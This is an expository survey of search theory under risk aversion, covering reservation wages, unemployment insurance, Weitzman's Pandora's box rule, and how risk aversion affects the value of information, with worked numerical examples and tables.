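Savings can also lead an employed worker to quit. If search is more productive while unemployed than while employed, she may save enough that her reservation wage rises above her current wage, and then quit to look for a better job. If search is more productive while employed, she may quit after her savings fall. A borrowing limit makes reservation wages more sensitive to wealth but does not change the direction of the effect.

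Which case is more realistic is an empirical question. Rendon cites Faberman and colleagues, who find higher offer rates among the employed, which would favour the reversal. Other economists have argued that unemployed people should receive more offers because they have more time to search. The answer probably differs between workers, since entry-level jobs lead to better ones only in some occupations.

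### Insurance and the jobs workers apply for

Unemployment benefits raise reservation wages even without risk aversion, because workers give up less income by waiting. They also reduce the effect of risk aversion. In the earlier example, a worker receives an income while she searches, cannot save, draws wages between 0 and 100, and has a discount rate of 5%. With an income of 40, her reservation wage is 80 under linear utility and 78.4 under square-root utility. If benefits raise that income to 60, her reservation wages become 84.4 and 83.7, so the gap shrinks from 1.6 to 0.7.

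This calculation holds the available jobs fixed. In a market, however, employers decide which jobs to create, and workers decide which ones to apply for. Economists call this directed search when workers can see the wages on offer. Better-paid jobs attract more applicants, so each applicant has a lower chance of getting one. A risk-averse worker can reduce her risk by applying for a job that pays less but is easier to get.

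In the economy-wide model in *Efficient Unemployment Insurance* (Acemoglu and Shimer, 1999), greater risk aversion lowers wages, unemployment and investment, and unemployment insurance has the opposite effects. Output is highest with no insurance if workers are risk neutral, but some insurance raises output if they are risk averse, because without it too many of them settle for safe jobs that produce little.

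In a simplified example of the trade-off, a worker can apply for one of three jobs and receives a benefit if her application fails. Each job's wage equals its output, and her utility is the square root of her income. The table leaves out the taxes that fund the benefit.

| Wage | Chance of getting the job | Average output | Average utility, benefit 10 | Average utility, benefit 30 | Average utility, benefit 50 |
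|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 48 | **6.83** | 7.29 | 7.61 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 6.58 | **7.74** | 8.54 |
| 150 | 30% | 45 | 5.89 | 7.51 | **8.62** |

With an unemployment benefit of 10, the risk-averse worker applies for a safer job and produces 48 on average. A benefit of 30 leads her to apply for the middle job, which has the highest average output but a greater risk of unemployment. With a benefit of 50, she applies for a job that is too risky, and average output falls to 45. A risk-neutral worker would choose the middle job even without a benefit, so insurance could not raise her output.

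On-the-job search complicates this argument, because a worker who starts in a safe, poorly paid job can move on later. Clymo, Denderski and colleagues (2025), in *The Job Ladder, Unemployment Risk, and Incomplete Markets*, find that this possibility can reduce, remove or reverse the inefficiency that risk aversion causes among the unemployed. In their model, jobs differ in how likely they are to end in unemployment, and there is a new inefficiency because employed workers are too cautious about moving to better jobs. More generous insurance can then increase job creation by getting workers started on the job ladder.

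In Acemoglu and Shimer's model, workers either all have the same savings or have CARA utility, so the model cannot show how rich and poor workers differ. In *The Effect of Wealth on Worker Productivity* (2024), Eeckhout and Sepahsalari let workers build up and spend savings, and let jobs differ in productivity. A worker with little saved applies for less productive jobs because she has too little to live on if her application fails. Eeckhout and Sepahsalari call this precautionary job search, by analogy with precautionary saving.

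In a 2020 draft, Eeckhout and Sepahsalari derive the condition for this pattern in a two-period version. Let c_e be the worker's consumption if her application succeeds and c_u her consumption if it fails. Richer workers apply for more productive jobs if

(u'(c_e) − u'(c_u)) / (u(c_e) − u(c_u)) < u''(c_e)/u'(c_e).

The left side equals u''/u' at some consumption level between c_u and c_e, by the mean value theorem. Under DARA, absolute risk aversion is higher at that level than at c_e, so u''/u' is more negative and the inequality holds. Under CARA and risk neutrality, the two sides are equal and wealth has no effect on where people apply. Quadratic utility makes richer people more averse to a given gamble, so the pattern reverses and the poor apply for the riskier jobs.

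The full model, which Eeckhout and Sepahsalari calibrate to the US economy, also accounts for why people who spend longer unemployed tend to end up with lower wages. Simpler directed-search models predict the opposite, because well-paid jobs are harder to get. In the full model, unemployed workers gradually spend their savings and apply for worse jobs. The calibrated effect of wealth is moderate, with workers who have few assets 7% more likely to find a job than workers who have many.

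Card and colleagues found that a lump sum worth two months' salary reduces the job-finding rate by 8 to 12%, which Eeckhout and Sepahsalari cite as evidence for the mechanism. This finding fits Danforth's prediction better than Rendon's reversal, at least for the people in that study. It does not show that they became choosier about wages, because people with more cash may instead have sent fewer applications.

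In the calibrated economy, higher unemployment benefits lead workers to apply for more productive jobs, which raises output per employed worker. But fewer people have jobs, and total output falls. Acemoglu and Shimer also find that benefits lead workers to apply for more productive jobs, but in their model moderate benefits raise total output, so the effect on total output depends on the model. Benefits can be worthwhile even when total output falls, because they protect people with little savings. Eeckhout and Sepahsalari find that unemployed workers would be best off with benefits of 46 to 62% of wages, depending on their savings, while the best level for employed workers is below 45%.

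Savings and credit can partly substitute for unemployment benefits. Shimer and Werning (2008), in *Liquidity and Insurance for the Unemployed*, distinguish between giving workers enough cash to keep their spending steady and insuring them against a long search. With CARA utility, the best policy pays unemployed workers a constant benefit, charges employed workers a fixed tax, and lets everyone save and borrow freely at a safe interest rate. With CRRA utility, the best benefits are nearly constant, and more elaborate schedules improve welfare by a minuscule amount. A worker who can save and borrow freely can spread the cost of a long search over the rest of her life, so a government gains little from adjusting her benefits each month as her savings shrink.

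## Can a risk-averse searcher prefer to search among riskier options?

A risk-averse worker who can apply for only one job has a reason to prefer a safe one, but a searcher who sees each offer before accepting it can prefer riskier options because she can reject low offers. Suppose each draw pays 100 or nothing with equal probability. For a CARA searcher with absolute risk aversion a = 0.05, a single draw has a certainty equivalent of 13.7. If she can draw as often as she likes at a cost of 2 per draw, she continues until she gets 100, and the whole search has a certainty equivalent of 95.8. If every draw paid 50 for certain, she would draw once and end up with 48.

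Kohn and Shavell proved that a searcher's threshold for accepting an offer falls as she becomes more risk averse. But if her risk aversion stays the same and the offers become riskier, her threshold can rise.

### Why the right to refuse makes dispersion valuable

A mean-preserving spread makes a distribution riskier without changing its average. For example, offers uniform between 0 and 100 are a mean-preserving spread of offers uniform between 40 and 60. A searcher with 50 in hand expects to gain 2.5 from a draw from the narrow distribution and 12.5 from a draw from the wide one, before subtracting the search cost. The expected gain is larger because the wide distribution contains much better offers, and she can refuse the much worse ones and keep her 50.

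A draw X leaves the searcher with max(X, z), where z is her best offer so far. This payoff is flat in X up to z and then rises one for one, so it is convex, and a mean-preserving spread of X cannot lower its average. Kohn and Shavell therefore conclude that under linear utility such a spread cannot lower the threshold.

Riskier prizes can raise the reservation value substantially. *Feasible Search Behavior* (Sato and Shirakawa, 2024) considers a risk-neutral searcher and holds the average prize fixed at μ, with all prizes between a lower limit and an upper limit H. If the prize is always μ, the reservation value is μ − c, where c is the search cost. The reservation value reaches its maximum, H − c/λ, if every prize is at one of the two limits, where λ is the probability of the upper one. With an average of 50, limits of 0 and 100 and a search cost of 2, the reservation value ranges from 48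 to 96.

A risk-averse searcher with a fallback worth z gets utility u(max(X, z)) from an offer X. This function is flat below z, kinks upwards at z and is concave above z. She can therefore gain from a spread that turns middling offers into a mixture of bad and excellent ones, because she can reject the bad ones, but she loses from a spread among offers she would accept anyway.

### When a spread lowers the threshold

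Kohn and Shavell show with two examples that a mean-preserving spread can raise or lower a risk-averse searcher's threshold. In one, she only inspects the offers, so the spread doesn't change the cost of a draw, and her threshold rises if offers above it become sufficiently more likely. In the other, she has to consume each sample, and her threshold falls if the spread affects only the bad ones.

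Restaurants illustrate the second possibility. A diner with square-root utility tries a new restaurant each period until she settles on one for good, and she discounts the future at 10% per period. One restaurant in ten serves meals worth 100 to her, and the rest serve meals worth 36. Her threshold s, in units of utility, solves

s − E[u(X)] = E[max(u(X) − s, 0)]/0.10,

which gives s = 8.2, the utility of a meal worth 67.2. Now suppose half of the mediocre restaurants get worse, to 16, and the other half improve to 56. The average meal is worth the same in money, and she still settles only for a 100. But the average utility of a trial meal falls from 6.40 to 6.17, so searching has become more unpleasant, and her threshold falls to 65.3.

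Kohn and Shavell also consider a spread that keeps the expected utility of a draw the same, instead of its expected money value. This spread can only raise the threshold, however risk-averse the searcher is. It is an ordinary mean-preserving spread when measured in utility, so the argument for linear utility applies. The cost of a draw also stays the same, even for the diner, because trial meals are as good on average as before.

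For example, someone with square-root utility is indifferent between a sure 49 and an even chance of 36 or 64, since both have an expected utility of 7. If inspecting an offer costs 0.2 units of utility, her threshold is 46.2 when every offer is 49 and 57.8 when offers are equally likely to be 36 or 64. The comparison favors the risky offers because they average 50 in money, 1 more than the safe offers. She requires that extra 1 to accept the risk in a single draw, but in a search she can avoid much of the risk by refusing the 36.

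If the average offer in money is held fixed, the answer depends on how risk averse the searcher is. The table compares the two uniform distributions for a CARA searcher who pays 2 per draw. The first two result columns give the certainty equivalent of a single offer she has to accept, excluding the draw's cost. The last two give her reservation value, which under CARA is also the certainty equivalent of the whole search.

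| Absolute risk aversion a | One offer, 40 to 60 | One offer, 0 to 100 | Search, 40 to 60 | Search, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk neutral) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.1 | 80.0 |
| 0.05 | 49.2 | 32.3 | 50.6 | 76.7 |
| 0.5 | 44.6 | 7.8 | 45.4 | 34.8 |

At a = 0.05 she much prefers the narrow distribution if she has to take the first offer, but the wide one if she can search. She prefers to search the narrow distribution only above about a = 0.35, where she would sell a 50% chance of winning 100 for 2. Beyond that point she cares mostly about the worst outcomes, and the narrow distribution always lets her stop after one draw with at least 38, while the wide one forces her to accept a low prize or risk paying for a long run of failures.

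The riskiness of a single offer is therefore a poor guide to the riskiness of a search. The wide offers have a standard deviation of 28.9, five times the 5.8 of the narrow ones. But for a risk-neutral searcher, the final payoff after costs has a standard deviation of 10.6 in the wide search and 4.2 in the narrow one, a ratio of only 2.5. Kohn and Shavell suggest that a more meaningful definition of risk might be based on the payoffs from an optimal search instead of on single draws.

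### Which option to look at first

So far the searcher has drawn from one distribution at a time. Often her options differ, and she also has to decide in what order to search them. Weitzman describes the options as closed boxes, each with its own cost and independent distribution of prizes, and calls the searcher Pandora. She may open as many boxes as she likes but can keep only one prize.

The solution gives each box a reservation value, calculated as for repeated draws. The searcher opens the box with the highest reservation value first, and stops when her best prize exceeds the reservation values of all the boxes still closed. Each value depends only on its own box, so she doesn't need to work through the possible sequences.

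Weitzman's main example is a firm that wants a cheaper production process and can develop two technologies. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Alpha is cheaper to develop, and its savings have a higher average, a better worst case and a lower variance. If the firm could develop only one, it should choose alpha, which nets 62.5 on average compared with 28 for omega.

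Yet the firm should develop omega first. Beyhaghi and Cai, who leave out discounting, give reservation values of 70 for alpha and 140 for omega, and an expected net payoff of 78 for the best plan. Starting with alpha yields 75, because the firm will want to try omega next whatever alpha saves, and so always pays for both. If it starts with omega, it has a one-in-five chance of succeeding and avoiding alpha's cost of 15, an average saving of 3. In Weitzman's own version, there is a 10% interest rate and omega takes two periods to develop instead of one, but starting with omega is still better, by 56.3 to 55.9.

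For a box that contains either a prize R with probability p or nothing, the reservation value is (pR − c)/p. If two such boxes have the same expected net gain, Pandora should open the one less likely to contain a prize. This assumes that she is risk neutral. Weitzman expected a curved utility function to shift search towards less risky boxes, and warned that the rule doesn't generalise easily.

### When Weitzman's rule survives concave utility

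The rule is easiest to preserve when utility applies only to the prize and costs are measured in utility. We can then replace each prize x with u(x), and Weitzman's proof applies unchanged. Chen and Urgun (2026) derive this version in *Schedules and Prioritization* as a special case of a more general theorem about someone who has several projects and can advance only one at a time.

Olszewski and Weber (2015), in *A more general Pandora's rule?*, ask how much further it extends if the searcher benefits from every prize she finds. Their example is a student who gets something out of each course she takes while choosing a major. They assume that utility is symmetric in the prizes and that more of one prize never makes another more valuable. A generalised version of the rule is then optimal for all costs and distributions only if utility has the form

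u(m) − f(m) + f(x_1) + … + f(x_n),

where m is the largest prize found and u, f and u − f never decrease. They also prove the converse. If only the best prize counts, f is zero and any increasing u will do, however concave. But a concave function of the total of all prizes doesn't have this form, because the value of one more prize then depends on the others. The rule can still work in particular cases. If all prizes are identical, for instance, she should open boxes in order of cost per unit of success probability.

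Search costs paid in money are harder to handle because each payment reduces the searcher's final wealth. The rule still holds under CARA (exponential) utility. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2012), in *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints*, study a general problem in which someone repeatedly chooses one of several processes to advance while the others wait. They show that with exponential utility it is optimal to rank the states of all the processes once, then always advance the process whose current state ranks highest. Weitzman's boxes fit this model if opening a box is one step and taking its prize is a second step that ends the search.

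The proof compares the order of two steps. Step i contributes an expected utility r_i from the chance that everything ends there, and multiplies the utility of whatever follows by a factor q_i. Taking i before j is better if

r_i + q_i·r_j > r_j + q_j·r_i.

Past spending cancels from both sides, as it does with repeated draws. A cost c multiplies later disutility by e^(ac), much as a delay multiplies later payoffs by a discount factor. Denardo, Park and Rothblum had already proved a version of this result in *Risk-Sensitive and Risk-Neutral Multiarmed Bandits* (2007). *Index Policies for Stochastic Search in a Forest* (2004) gave an index rule for research projects in which some steps become possible only after others succeed, again with linear or exponential utility.

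The order of the boxes can change, however. Under CARA, the reservation value of a box solves the same equation as for repeated draws. For Weitzman's two technologies without discounting, it gives these values:

| Absolute risk aversion a | Coin flip for 100 or nothing | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk neutral) | 50.0 | 70.0 | 140.0 |
| 0.005 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 110.8 |
| 0.01 | 38.0 | 67.3 | 3.2 |

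The order reverses at about a = 0.0082, where the searcher would sell the coin flip for 40. At a = 0.01 she develops alpha and then stops, whatever it saves. This degree of risk aversion is quite ordinary, whereas reversing the preference in the uniform example took an extreme one. Omega costs ten times as much to try as one of the uniform offers and fails four times out of five. Weitzman's prediction is right for this pair, but the uniform example shows that even a strongly risk-averse searcher can prefer more spread-out offers when draws are cheap.

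With other concave utility functions, a box may not have a single reservation value. A searcher with logarithmic utility and 60 of other wealth would leave omega closed if it were the only box and she had no prize yet, because the risk of losing 20 would outweigh the possible gain. With a prize of 55 in hand, she would open it. If alpha is also available, she opens omega first, because she can still open alpha if omega's prize is low. With only 30 of other wealth, she would open alpha first and then stop. Spending during the search can have the same effect as starting with less wealth, so she can't rely on her initial ranking throughout.

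The rule also assumes that she must open a box before taking its prize. In *Pandora's Rules in the Laboratory*, Lykopoulos, Voucharas and Xefteris compare this with a version in which she must open at least one box but may then take the other unopened. The risky box contains 100 with probability 0.25, the safe box contains a known amount X below 100 with probability 0.5, and opening either costs 20.

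A risk-neutral searcher who can take only a box she has inspected starts with the risky one when X is below 60. For a risk-averse searcher with a = 0.005, this cutoff falls to about 46, so risk aversion favours the safe box. If a searcher may take a box without opening it, she always starts with the risky one, whether she is risk-neutral or risk-averse. Whichever box she opens first, she can take the other unopened if the first is empty, so either order costs 20 in total and leaves a 37.5% chance of no prize. The order matters only when both boxes contain a prize. She then gets 100 if she started with the risky box and X if she started with the safe one, so anyone who prefers more money to less should inspect the risky box.

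### When the searcher does not know the distribution

Another kind of risk arises when the searcher is unsure what the market offers. Kohn and Shavell compare two people, A and N, who have the same utility function and the same beliefs about the next draw. N treats every later draw as coming independently from that same distribution. A knows that the draws will reveal something about the market and revises her beliefs after each one. Kohn and Shavell prove that A's threshold is at least as high as N's if both can return to earlier offers.

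When an offer is exactly at N's threshold, N is indifferent between keeping it and drawing once more before stopping. A can follow the same plan and expects the same from it, because they agree about the next draw. But A may also learn that the market is better than she thought, and can then continue searching. If the news is bad, she returns to the offer she had, so learning adds a possible gain and no loss.

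Suppose, for instance, that a market is equally likely to be good or bad. In a good market half the offers are 50 and half are 100, in a bad one all are 0, and each draw costs 5. N expects 100 a quarter of the time on every draw and, if risk neutral, has a threshold of 80. For A, an offer of 50 is good news, because further search in a good market is worth 90. Her threshold z satisfies

z = −5 + 0.25·100 + 0.25·90 + 0.5·z,

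so z = 85. Kohn and Shavell also derive an upper limit for A's threshold by imagining that someone tells her the true distribution after one more draw. In this example a single draw does reveal the truth, so 85 is also the upper limit.

If A cannot return to earlier offers, the last term disappears, because a bad market leaves her with nothing. Her threshold falls to 42.5, while N's remains at 80. N expects to find a 100 eventually, but A knows that if the first draw is 0, all the others will be too.

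Risk aversion makes recall matter even more. These are the thresholds when both have CARA utility and pay in money:

| Absolute risk aversion a | N | A with recall | A without recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk neutral) | 80.0 | 85.0 | 42.5 |
| 0.05 | 56.8 | 81.6 | 8.7 |

Risk aversion lowers N's threshold by 23, because N fears paying 5 for each of a long series of failed draws. With recall, A's threshold falls by only 3.4, because she learns from one draw whether to continue and loses just 5 if the market is bad. Without recall, she has to give up her current offer to continue and may do worse if the market is bad, so she accepts almost any offer.

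These comparisons assume that the searcher has definite probabilities for the possible markets. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) drops that assumption and studies search under ambiguity. Even with definite probabilities, learning makes it much harder to choose an order when the boxes differ. Weitzman thought it plausible that the searcher should favour a box whose prize is closely correlated with the others, since opening it also tells her about them, but he found no simple rule that accounts for this. Beyhaghi and Cai report that Chawla and colleagues later showed that, when prizes are correlated, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of what the best predetermined order would achieve.

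## Is information worth more to a risk-averse decision-maker?

People also buy information on its own before a decision. An oil company can survey a field before it drills, and a patient can take a test before she agrees to treatment. Risk aversion leads some people to pay more for such information, since it protects them from mistakes, but it leads others to pay less.

Hilton (1981), in *The Determinants of Information Value*, found that no characteristic of the decision-maker, including risk aversion, consistently raises or consistently lowers the value of information. Gould (1974), in *Risk, stochastic preference, and the value of information*, had already shown that greater uncertainty beforehand does not always make information more valuable. If the choice is simply whether to accept a gamble, however, the effect of risk aversion depends mainly on what the person would do without the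 information.

### A gamble for 100

Suppose a gamble wins 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 100 with probability 0.4. Before accepting or rejecting it, a person can pay I to learn the result. A risk-neutral person would accept without the information and gain 20 on average. With it, she would accept only when she was going to win, and gain 60 on average, so she would pay up to 40.

Now let her have CARA utility, −e^(−aw), so that her initial wealth doesn't matter. If she buys the information, she ends up with 100 − I or −I, and her expected utility is

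−e^(aI)·(0.6e^(−100a) + 0.4).

If she would otherwise accept the gamble, the alternative gives her −(0.6e^(−100a) + 0.4e^(100a)). Setting the two equal gives the most she would pay:

I = (1/a)·ln[(0.6e^(−100a) + 0.4e^(100a)) / (0.6e^(−100a) + 0.4)].

If she would otherwise reject it, the alternative gives her −1, and the most she would pay is

I = −(1/a)·ln(0.6e^(−100a) + 0.4).

She switches from accepting to rejecting where 0.6e^(−100a) + 0.4e^(100a) = 1. The solution is e^(100a) = 1.5, or a ≈ 0.00405.

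The table shows her certainty equivalents for the gamble, with and without free information. Under CARA, the most she would pay for the information is the first minus the second, with the second replaced by zero if she would reject the gamble without information.

| Absolute risk aversion a | Coin flip for 100 or nothing | Gamble without information | Gamble with free information | Most she would pay |
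|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk neutral) | 50.0 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| 0.002 | 47.5 | 10.2 | 57.6 | 47.4 |
| 0.00405 | 45.0 | 0.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| 0.01 | 38.0 | −26.9 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| 0.05 | 13.7 | −81.7 | 18.1 | 18.1 |

Risk aversion makes the gamble less attractive with or without information. Up to the switch, the gamble loses 20 in value without information but only 5 with it, so the information becomes more valuable as insurance against the loss of 100. Beyond the switch, she would reject the gamble without information, and rejecting it is worth zero to her however risk averse she is. The information now gives her a chance to win, but she has to pay for it even if the news is bad. The more risk averse she is, the less she will pay for that chance.

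The peak at the switch agrees with *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* (Delquié, 2008), which shows that for any utility function, under fairly general conditions, information is worth most, in units of utility, to someone who is indifferent between her options beforehand. The stronger her initial preference, the less likely the information is to change her mind.

A person who would reject the gamble may still pay more for information than a risk-neutral person would, as the row for a = 0.01 shows. She pays less than 40 only when a is above about 0.0167, the level at which she would sell the coin flip for 31.

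### Comparing any two people

If two people would both reject a gamble X without information, the more risk-averse one will pay no more for perfect information than the other, even without CARA utility. Buying the information at price I gives each of them a gamble that pays max(X, 0) − I, while not buying it leaves their wealth unchanged. If the less risk-averse person is indifferent between the two, the gamble's certainty equivalent is zero for her. It is no higher for the more risk-averse person, so he would pay at most I.

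If both would accept X without information, each compares X with max(X, 0) − I. Buying the information turns every loss larger than I into a loss of exactly I. It makes all other outcomes worse, but never worse than a loss of I. A concave transformation of utility gives more weight to the improvements, which all occur below −I, and less to the reductions, which all occur above it. So if the less risk-averse person is indifferent to buying, the more risk-averse person will want to buy.

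Abbas and colleagues (2013) prove both results in *Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information* and add that one person has to be more risk averse than the other only over the range of outcomes the gamble can produce. *The Effect of Risk Aversion on the Expected Value of Perfect Information* (Mehrez, 1985) shows that when a project's average payoff is zero or negative, a risk-neutral person will pay at least as much for perfect information as any risk-averse person. If the odds in the example are reversed, giving a 0.4 chance of winning, the risk-neutral person again pays up to 40, but the most a risk-averse person will pay falls to 37.6 at a = 0.002, 29.1 at a = 0.01 and 10.1 at a = 0.05.

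Favourable projects are probably the more common case for companies, because they seldom study a project closely unless it looks promising. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, considers an oil well worth $10 million on average. Its value follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation is $20 million, so the well has a 31% chance of losing money. Perfect information about the well would be worth $3.96 million to a risk-neutral company and $4.90 million to one with CARA utility and a = 0.01 per million dollars. The risk-averse company would drill without the information, since its certainty equivalent for the well is $8 million.

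### Imperfect information

Most real information is imperfect. Abbas and colleagues study information that reveals only that the outcome lies in a certain set. If two people would both reject the gamble, the more risk-averse one still values such information less, but if both would accept the gamble, the more risk-averse one no longer always values the information more.

For example, suppose an investment gains 1,000 with probability 0.599, loses 10 with probability 0.4 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.001. A warning service reveals only whether the investment will lose 10. The three people in the table have CARA utility, and all would invest without the service.

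| Absolute risk aversion a | Warning of the small loss | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk neutral) | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.003 | 8.9 | 23.4 |
| 0.006 | 5.0 | 120.6 |

The warning doesn't protect the investor from the large loss, and she has to pay for the warning even when that loss occurs. The large loss accounts for 4% of her expected disutility at a = 0.003 and 49% at a = 0.006, so at the higher value she is reluctant to pay for anything that would leave her even poorer if that loss occurred. Perfect information prevents both losses, and its value keeps rising as a increases.

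Imperfect information can still be worth more to a risk-averse person. Bickel's oil company could commission a $2 million seismic survey whose result has a correlation of 0.5 with the well's value. By Bickel's formulas, the survey is worth $0.83 million if the company is risk neutral and $1.26 million if it is risk averse with a = 0.01. Risk aversion raises the survey's value by about half, but the survey still costs more than it is worth. It is also worth much less than half as much as perfect information, so the correlation of 0.5 is a misleading guide to its value.

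A company that sells information may not know how risk averse its customers are. Lawrence (1992), in *Attitude towards risk, prospect variability, and the value of imperfect information*, builds on Blair and Romano's criterion for perfect information to give a test that requires only risk-neutral calculations. The seller compares the payoff of the best choice without information to the payoff a risk-neutral customer would expect after each possible message. If the second is sufficiently more variable than the first, no risk-averse customer will pay more for the information than a risk-neutral one. Unlike a risk-neutral customer, a risk-averse customer cares about how information changes the spread of her wealth as well as its average.

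### Why no one values every signal more

Each comparison so far concerned a particular gamble and a particular piece of information. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, shows that with a finite number of options, a more risk-averse person neither values every possible signal more nor values every possible signal less, except in knife-edge cases.

The proof uses a value function V(p), which gives the expected utility of a person's best option when she holds the belief p. One person values every signal more than a second person does, whatever beliefs they start from, exactly when the first person's value function minus the second's is convex. This is because a signal spreads out beliefs, which raises the average of a convex function.

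In the gamble for 100, let p be the probability of winning. The value function V is flat where the decision-maker rejects the gamble, rises in a straight line where she accepts it, and has a convex kink where she switches. The kink is at p = 0.5 for a risk-neutral person and at p = 0.73 for a person with a = 0.01. Subtracting either person's value function from the other's makes the subtracted function's kink concave, so neither difference is convex.

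Two signals show what this means in practice. Both people start with a belief of 0.6.

- One signal moves the belief to 0.45 or 0.65. The risk-neutral person would pay up to 2.5 for it, because she rejects the gamble at 0.45. It is worthless to the risk-averse person, who rejects in both cases.
- Another moves the belief to 0.55 or 0.80. It is worthless to the risk-neutral person, who accepts in both cases. The risk-averse person would pay up to 3.3 for it, because she accepts at 0.80.

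Risk aversion changes how convincing evidence must be before a person acts, and therefore which evidence is useful to her. This goes further than Hilton's result because it rules out a ranking over all signals in nearly every such problem.

*Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility* (2025) and *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) describe when such a ranking does exist. According to both, one person values all information more than another exactly when her problem is equivalent to the other's plus a further decision that uses the same information. For example, a company that must decide both whether to drill and whether to build a pipeline values every survey at least as much as a company that decides only whether to drill. Greater risk aversion usually isn't equivalent to adding such a decision.

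### How she pays for it

The usual definition of the value of information assumes the buyer pays a fixed sum before she learns anything. Other ways of paying can change the effect of risk aversion. Suppose the seller of information about the gamble for 100 collects a fee only after predicting a win, or only after predicting a loss. The table gives the highest fee the buyer would accept in each case.

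| Absolute risk aversion a | Fee in advance | Fee only if she will win | Fee only if she would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk neutral) | 40.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| 0.002 | 47.4 | 82.9 | 100.0 |
| 0.00405 | 55.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.01 | 47.7 | 100.0 | 66.7 |
| 0.05 | 18.1 | 100.0 | 18.2 |

If she pays only when she will win, the maximum fee she would accept never falls as she becomes more risk-averse. Someone who would otherwise reject the gamble cannot lose under this arrangement, so she accepts any fee up to 100. If she pays only when she would lose, the maximum fee never rises as she becomes more risk-averse. Someone who would otherwise accept the gamble replaces a loss of 100 with the fee, so her attitude to risk doesn't affect the most she would pay. The rise and fall in the first column therefore depends partly on paying in advance.

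Wealth also matters if utility is not CARA. A person with logarithmic utility accepts the gamble without information if her wealth is above about 257. She would pay up to 53.7 for the information at wealth 200, 55.1 at 257 and 43.6 at 1,000. She becomes less risk averse as she grows richer, so she moves through the pattern in the opposite direction.

Under CARA, the most a person would pay for information is the same at every wealth level. Whitmeyer nevertheless proves that information is more valuable to a CARA decision-maker who has less wealth or more background risk (risk unrelated to the decision). These results are consistent because Whitmeyer measures value in utility. Each unit of money adds more utility when wealth is lower, so a poorer person would make more effort to get the information but would not pay more for it.

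### Medical tests

Someone who rejects a gamble is left with a sure thing. A patient who may be ill has no sure option, because both treatment and no treatment are gambles. Bleichrodt, Crainich and colleagues (2020), in *Risk aversion and the value of diagnostic tests*, study a treatment that helps the sick and harms the healthy, along with a perfect test for the disease. They assume that a treated healthy patient is still better off than a treated sick one.

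Treatment is the safer choice when it improves the worst outcome and lowers the best one, so more risk-averse patients accept it at a lower probability of disease. Suppose a healthy patient has 40 healthy years ahead without treatment and 35 with it, while a sick patient has 10 without treatment and 25 with it. A risk-neutral patient chooses treatment if the probability of disease exceeds 25%, and a patient with logarithmic utility chooses it above 12.7%.

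Bleichrodt and colleagues measure the value of the test by how much health a patient would give up to take it. In the example, it has these values:

| Probability of disease | Risk-neutral patient | Patient with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 20% | 3.0 years | 3.6 years |
| 50% | 2.5 years | 2.0 years |

At a probability of 10%, neither patient would choose treatment without the test. Treatment after a positive result raises the worst outcome from 10 years to 25, so the test narrows the range of possible outcomes. At 50%, both would choose treatment without the test. Skipping treatment after a negative result raises the best outcome from 35 years to 40, so the test widens the range. Bleichrodt and colleagues prove that the more risk-averse patient values the test more at low probabilities and less at high ones. The switch happens at a single probability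 between the two patients' treatment thresholds, about 23% in this example.

Earlier work had found this pattern only for CARA utility, in numerical examples, or in comparisons with a risk-neutral patient. The general proof requires a perfect test. It also expresses the test's value in units of health, so it doesn't directly show how much money patients would pay.

Bleichrodt and colleagues also consider an "ex post" value, which compares the initial uncertainty with the certain outcomes patients face after the result. By this measure, more risk-averse patients always benefit more from the test, because removing uncertainty counts as a benefit in itself. This measure may be useful for judging how well off patients are afterwards. But a patient who maximises expected utility decides whether to take the test before she knows the result, and the test has value to her only if it might change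 her treatment.

*Considering Risk Aversion in Economic Evaluation* (2023) describes a similar case in decisions about new health technologies, using a model in which risk aversion comes from overweighting bad outcomes. A risk-averse decision-maker may both keep an existing treatment for longer and place less value on research into the alternative, which could look like indifference to evidence.

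### Investors who choose how much to stake

An investor can usually decide how much to stake as well as whether to invest. This gives a less risk-averse investor another reason to value information, because she will stake more when she acts on it.

If an investor with CARA utility and risk aversion a stakes x on an asset that gains R per unit, and pays I for information, her expected utility is −e^(aI)·E[e^(−axR)]. This depends on a only through the products aI and ax, so an investor who is half as risk averse stakes twice as much and will pay up to twice as much for the same information.

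Suppose each unit staked on the earlier gamble wins 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 with probability 0.4, and a signal predicts the result correctly 80% of the time. The investor cannot bet against the gamble. The table compares a fixed stake of 100 with a stake she chooses.

| Absolute risk aversion a | Value of the signal, stake fixed at 100 | Value of the signal, stake chosen freely |
|---|---|---|
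| 0 (risk neutral) | 20.0 | Unlimited |
| 0.002 | 25.7 | 81.8 |
| 0.00405 | 31.5 | 40.4 |
| 0.01 | 18.1 | 16.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

If the investor's stake is fixed, the value of the signal rises and then falls as her risk aversion (a) increases, reaching zero once she would reject the gamble even after good news. If she can choose her stake, the value only falls, because a more risk-averse investor stakes so little that better information can't save or earn her much. At a = 0.002, she stakes about 101 without the signal and 448 after good news, while at a = 0.05 she stakes about 4 and 18.

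Kihlstrom (2022), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Information for Investors*, attributes the CARA case to an unpublished 1985 paper by Losq and Sobti. He notes that their argument is quite specific to CARA, but several CRRA examples in his survey suggest that the conclusion extends beyond it. Willinger (1989), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Information*, used a simple portfolio model to re-examine earlier results by Freixas and Kihlstrom, and found that the relationship between risk aversion and the value of information depends on a "local" property.

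A broader theorem in *A Normalized Value for Information Purchases* (Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano, 2017) requires instead that every available investment has an average return of zero or less, given what investors initially believe. Without new information, a risk-averse investor therefore keeps her money and bears no risk. If she buys information, she pays for certain but may not profit from it, so the purchase is itself a risky investment.

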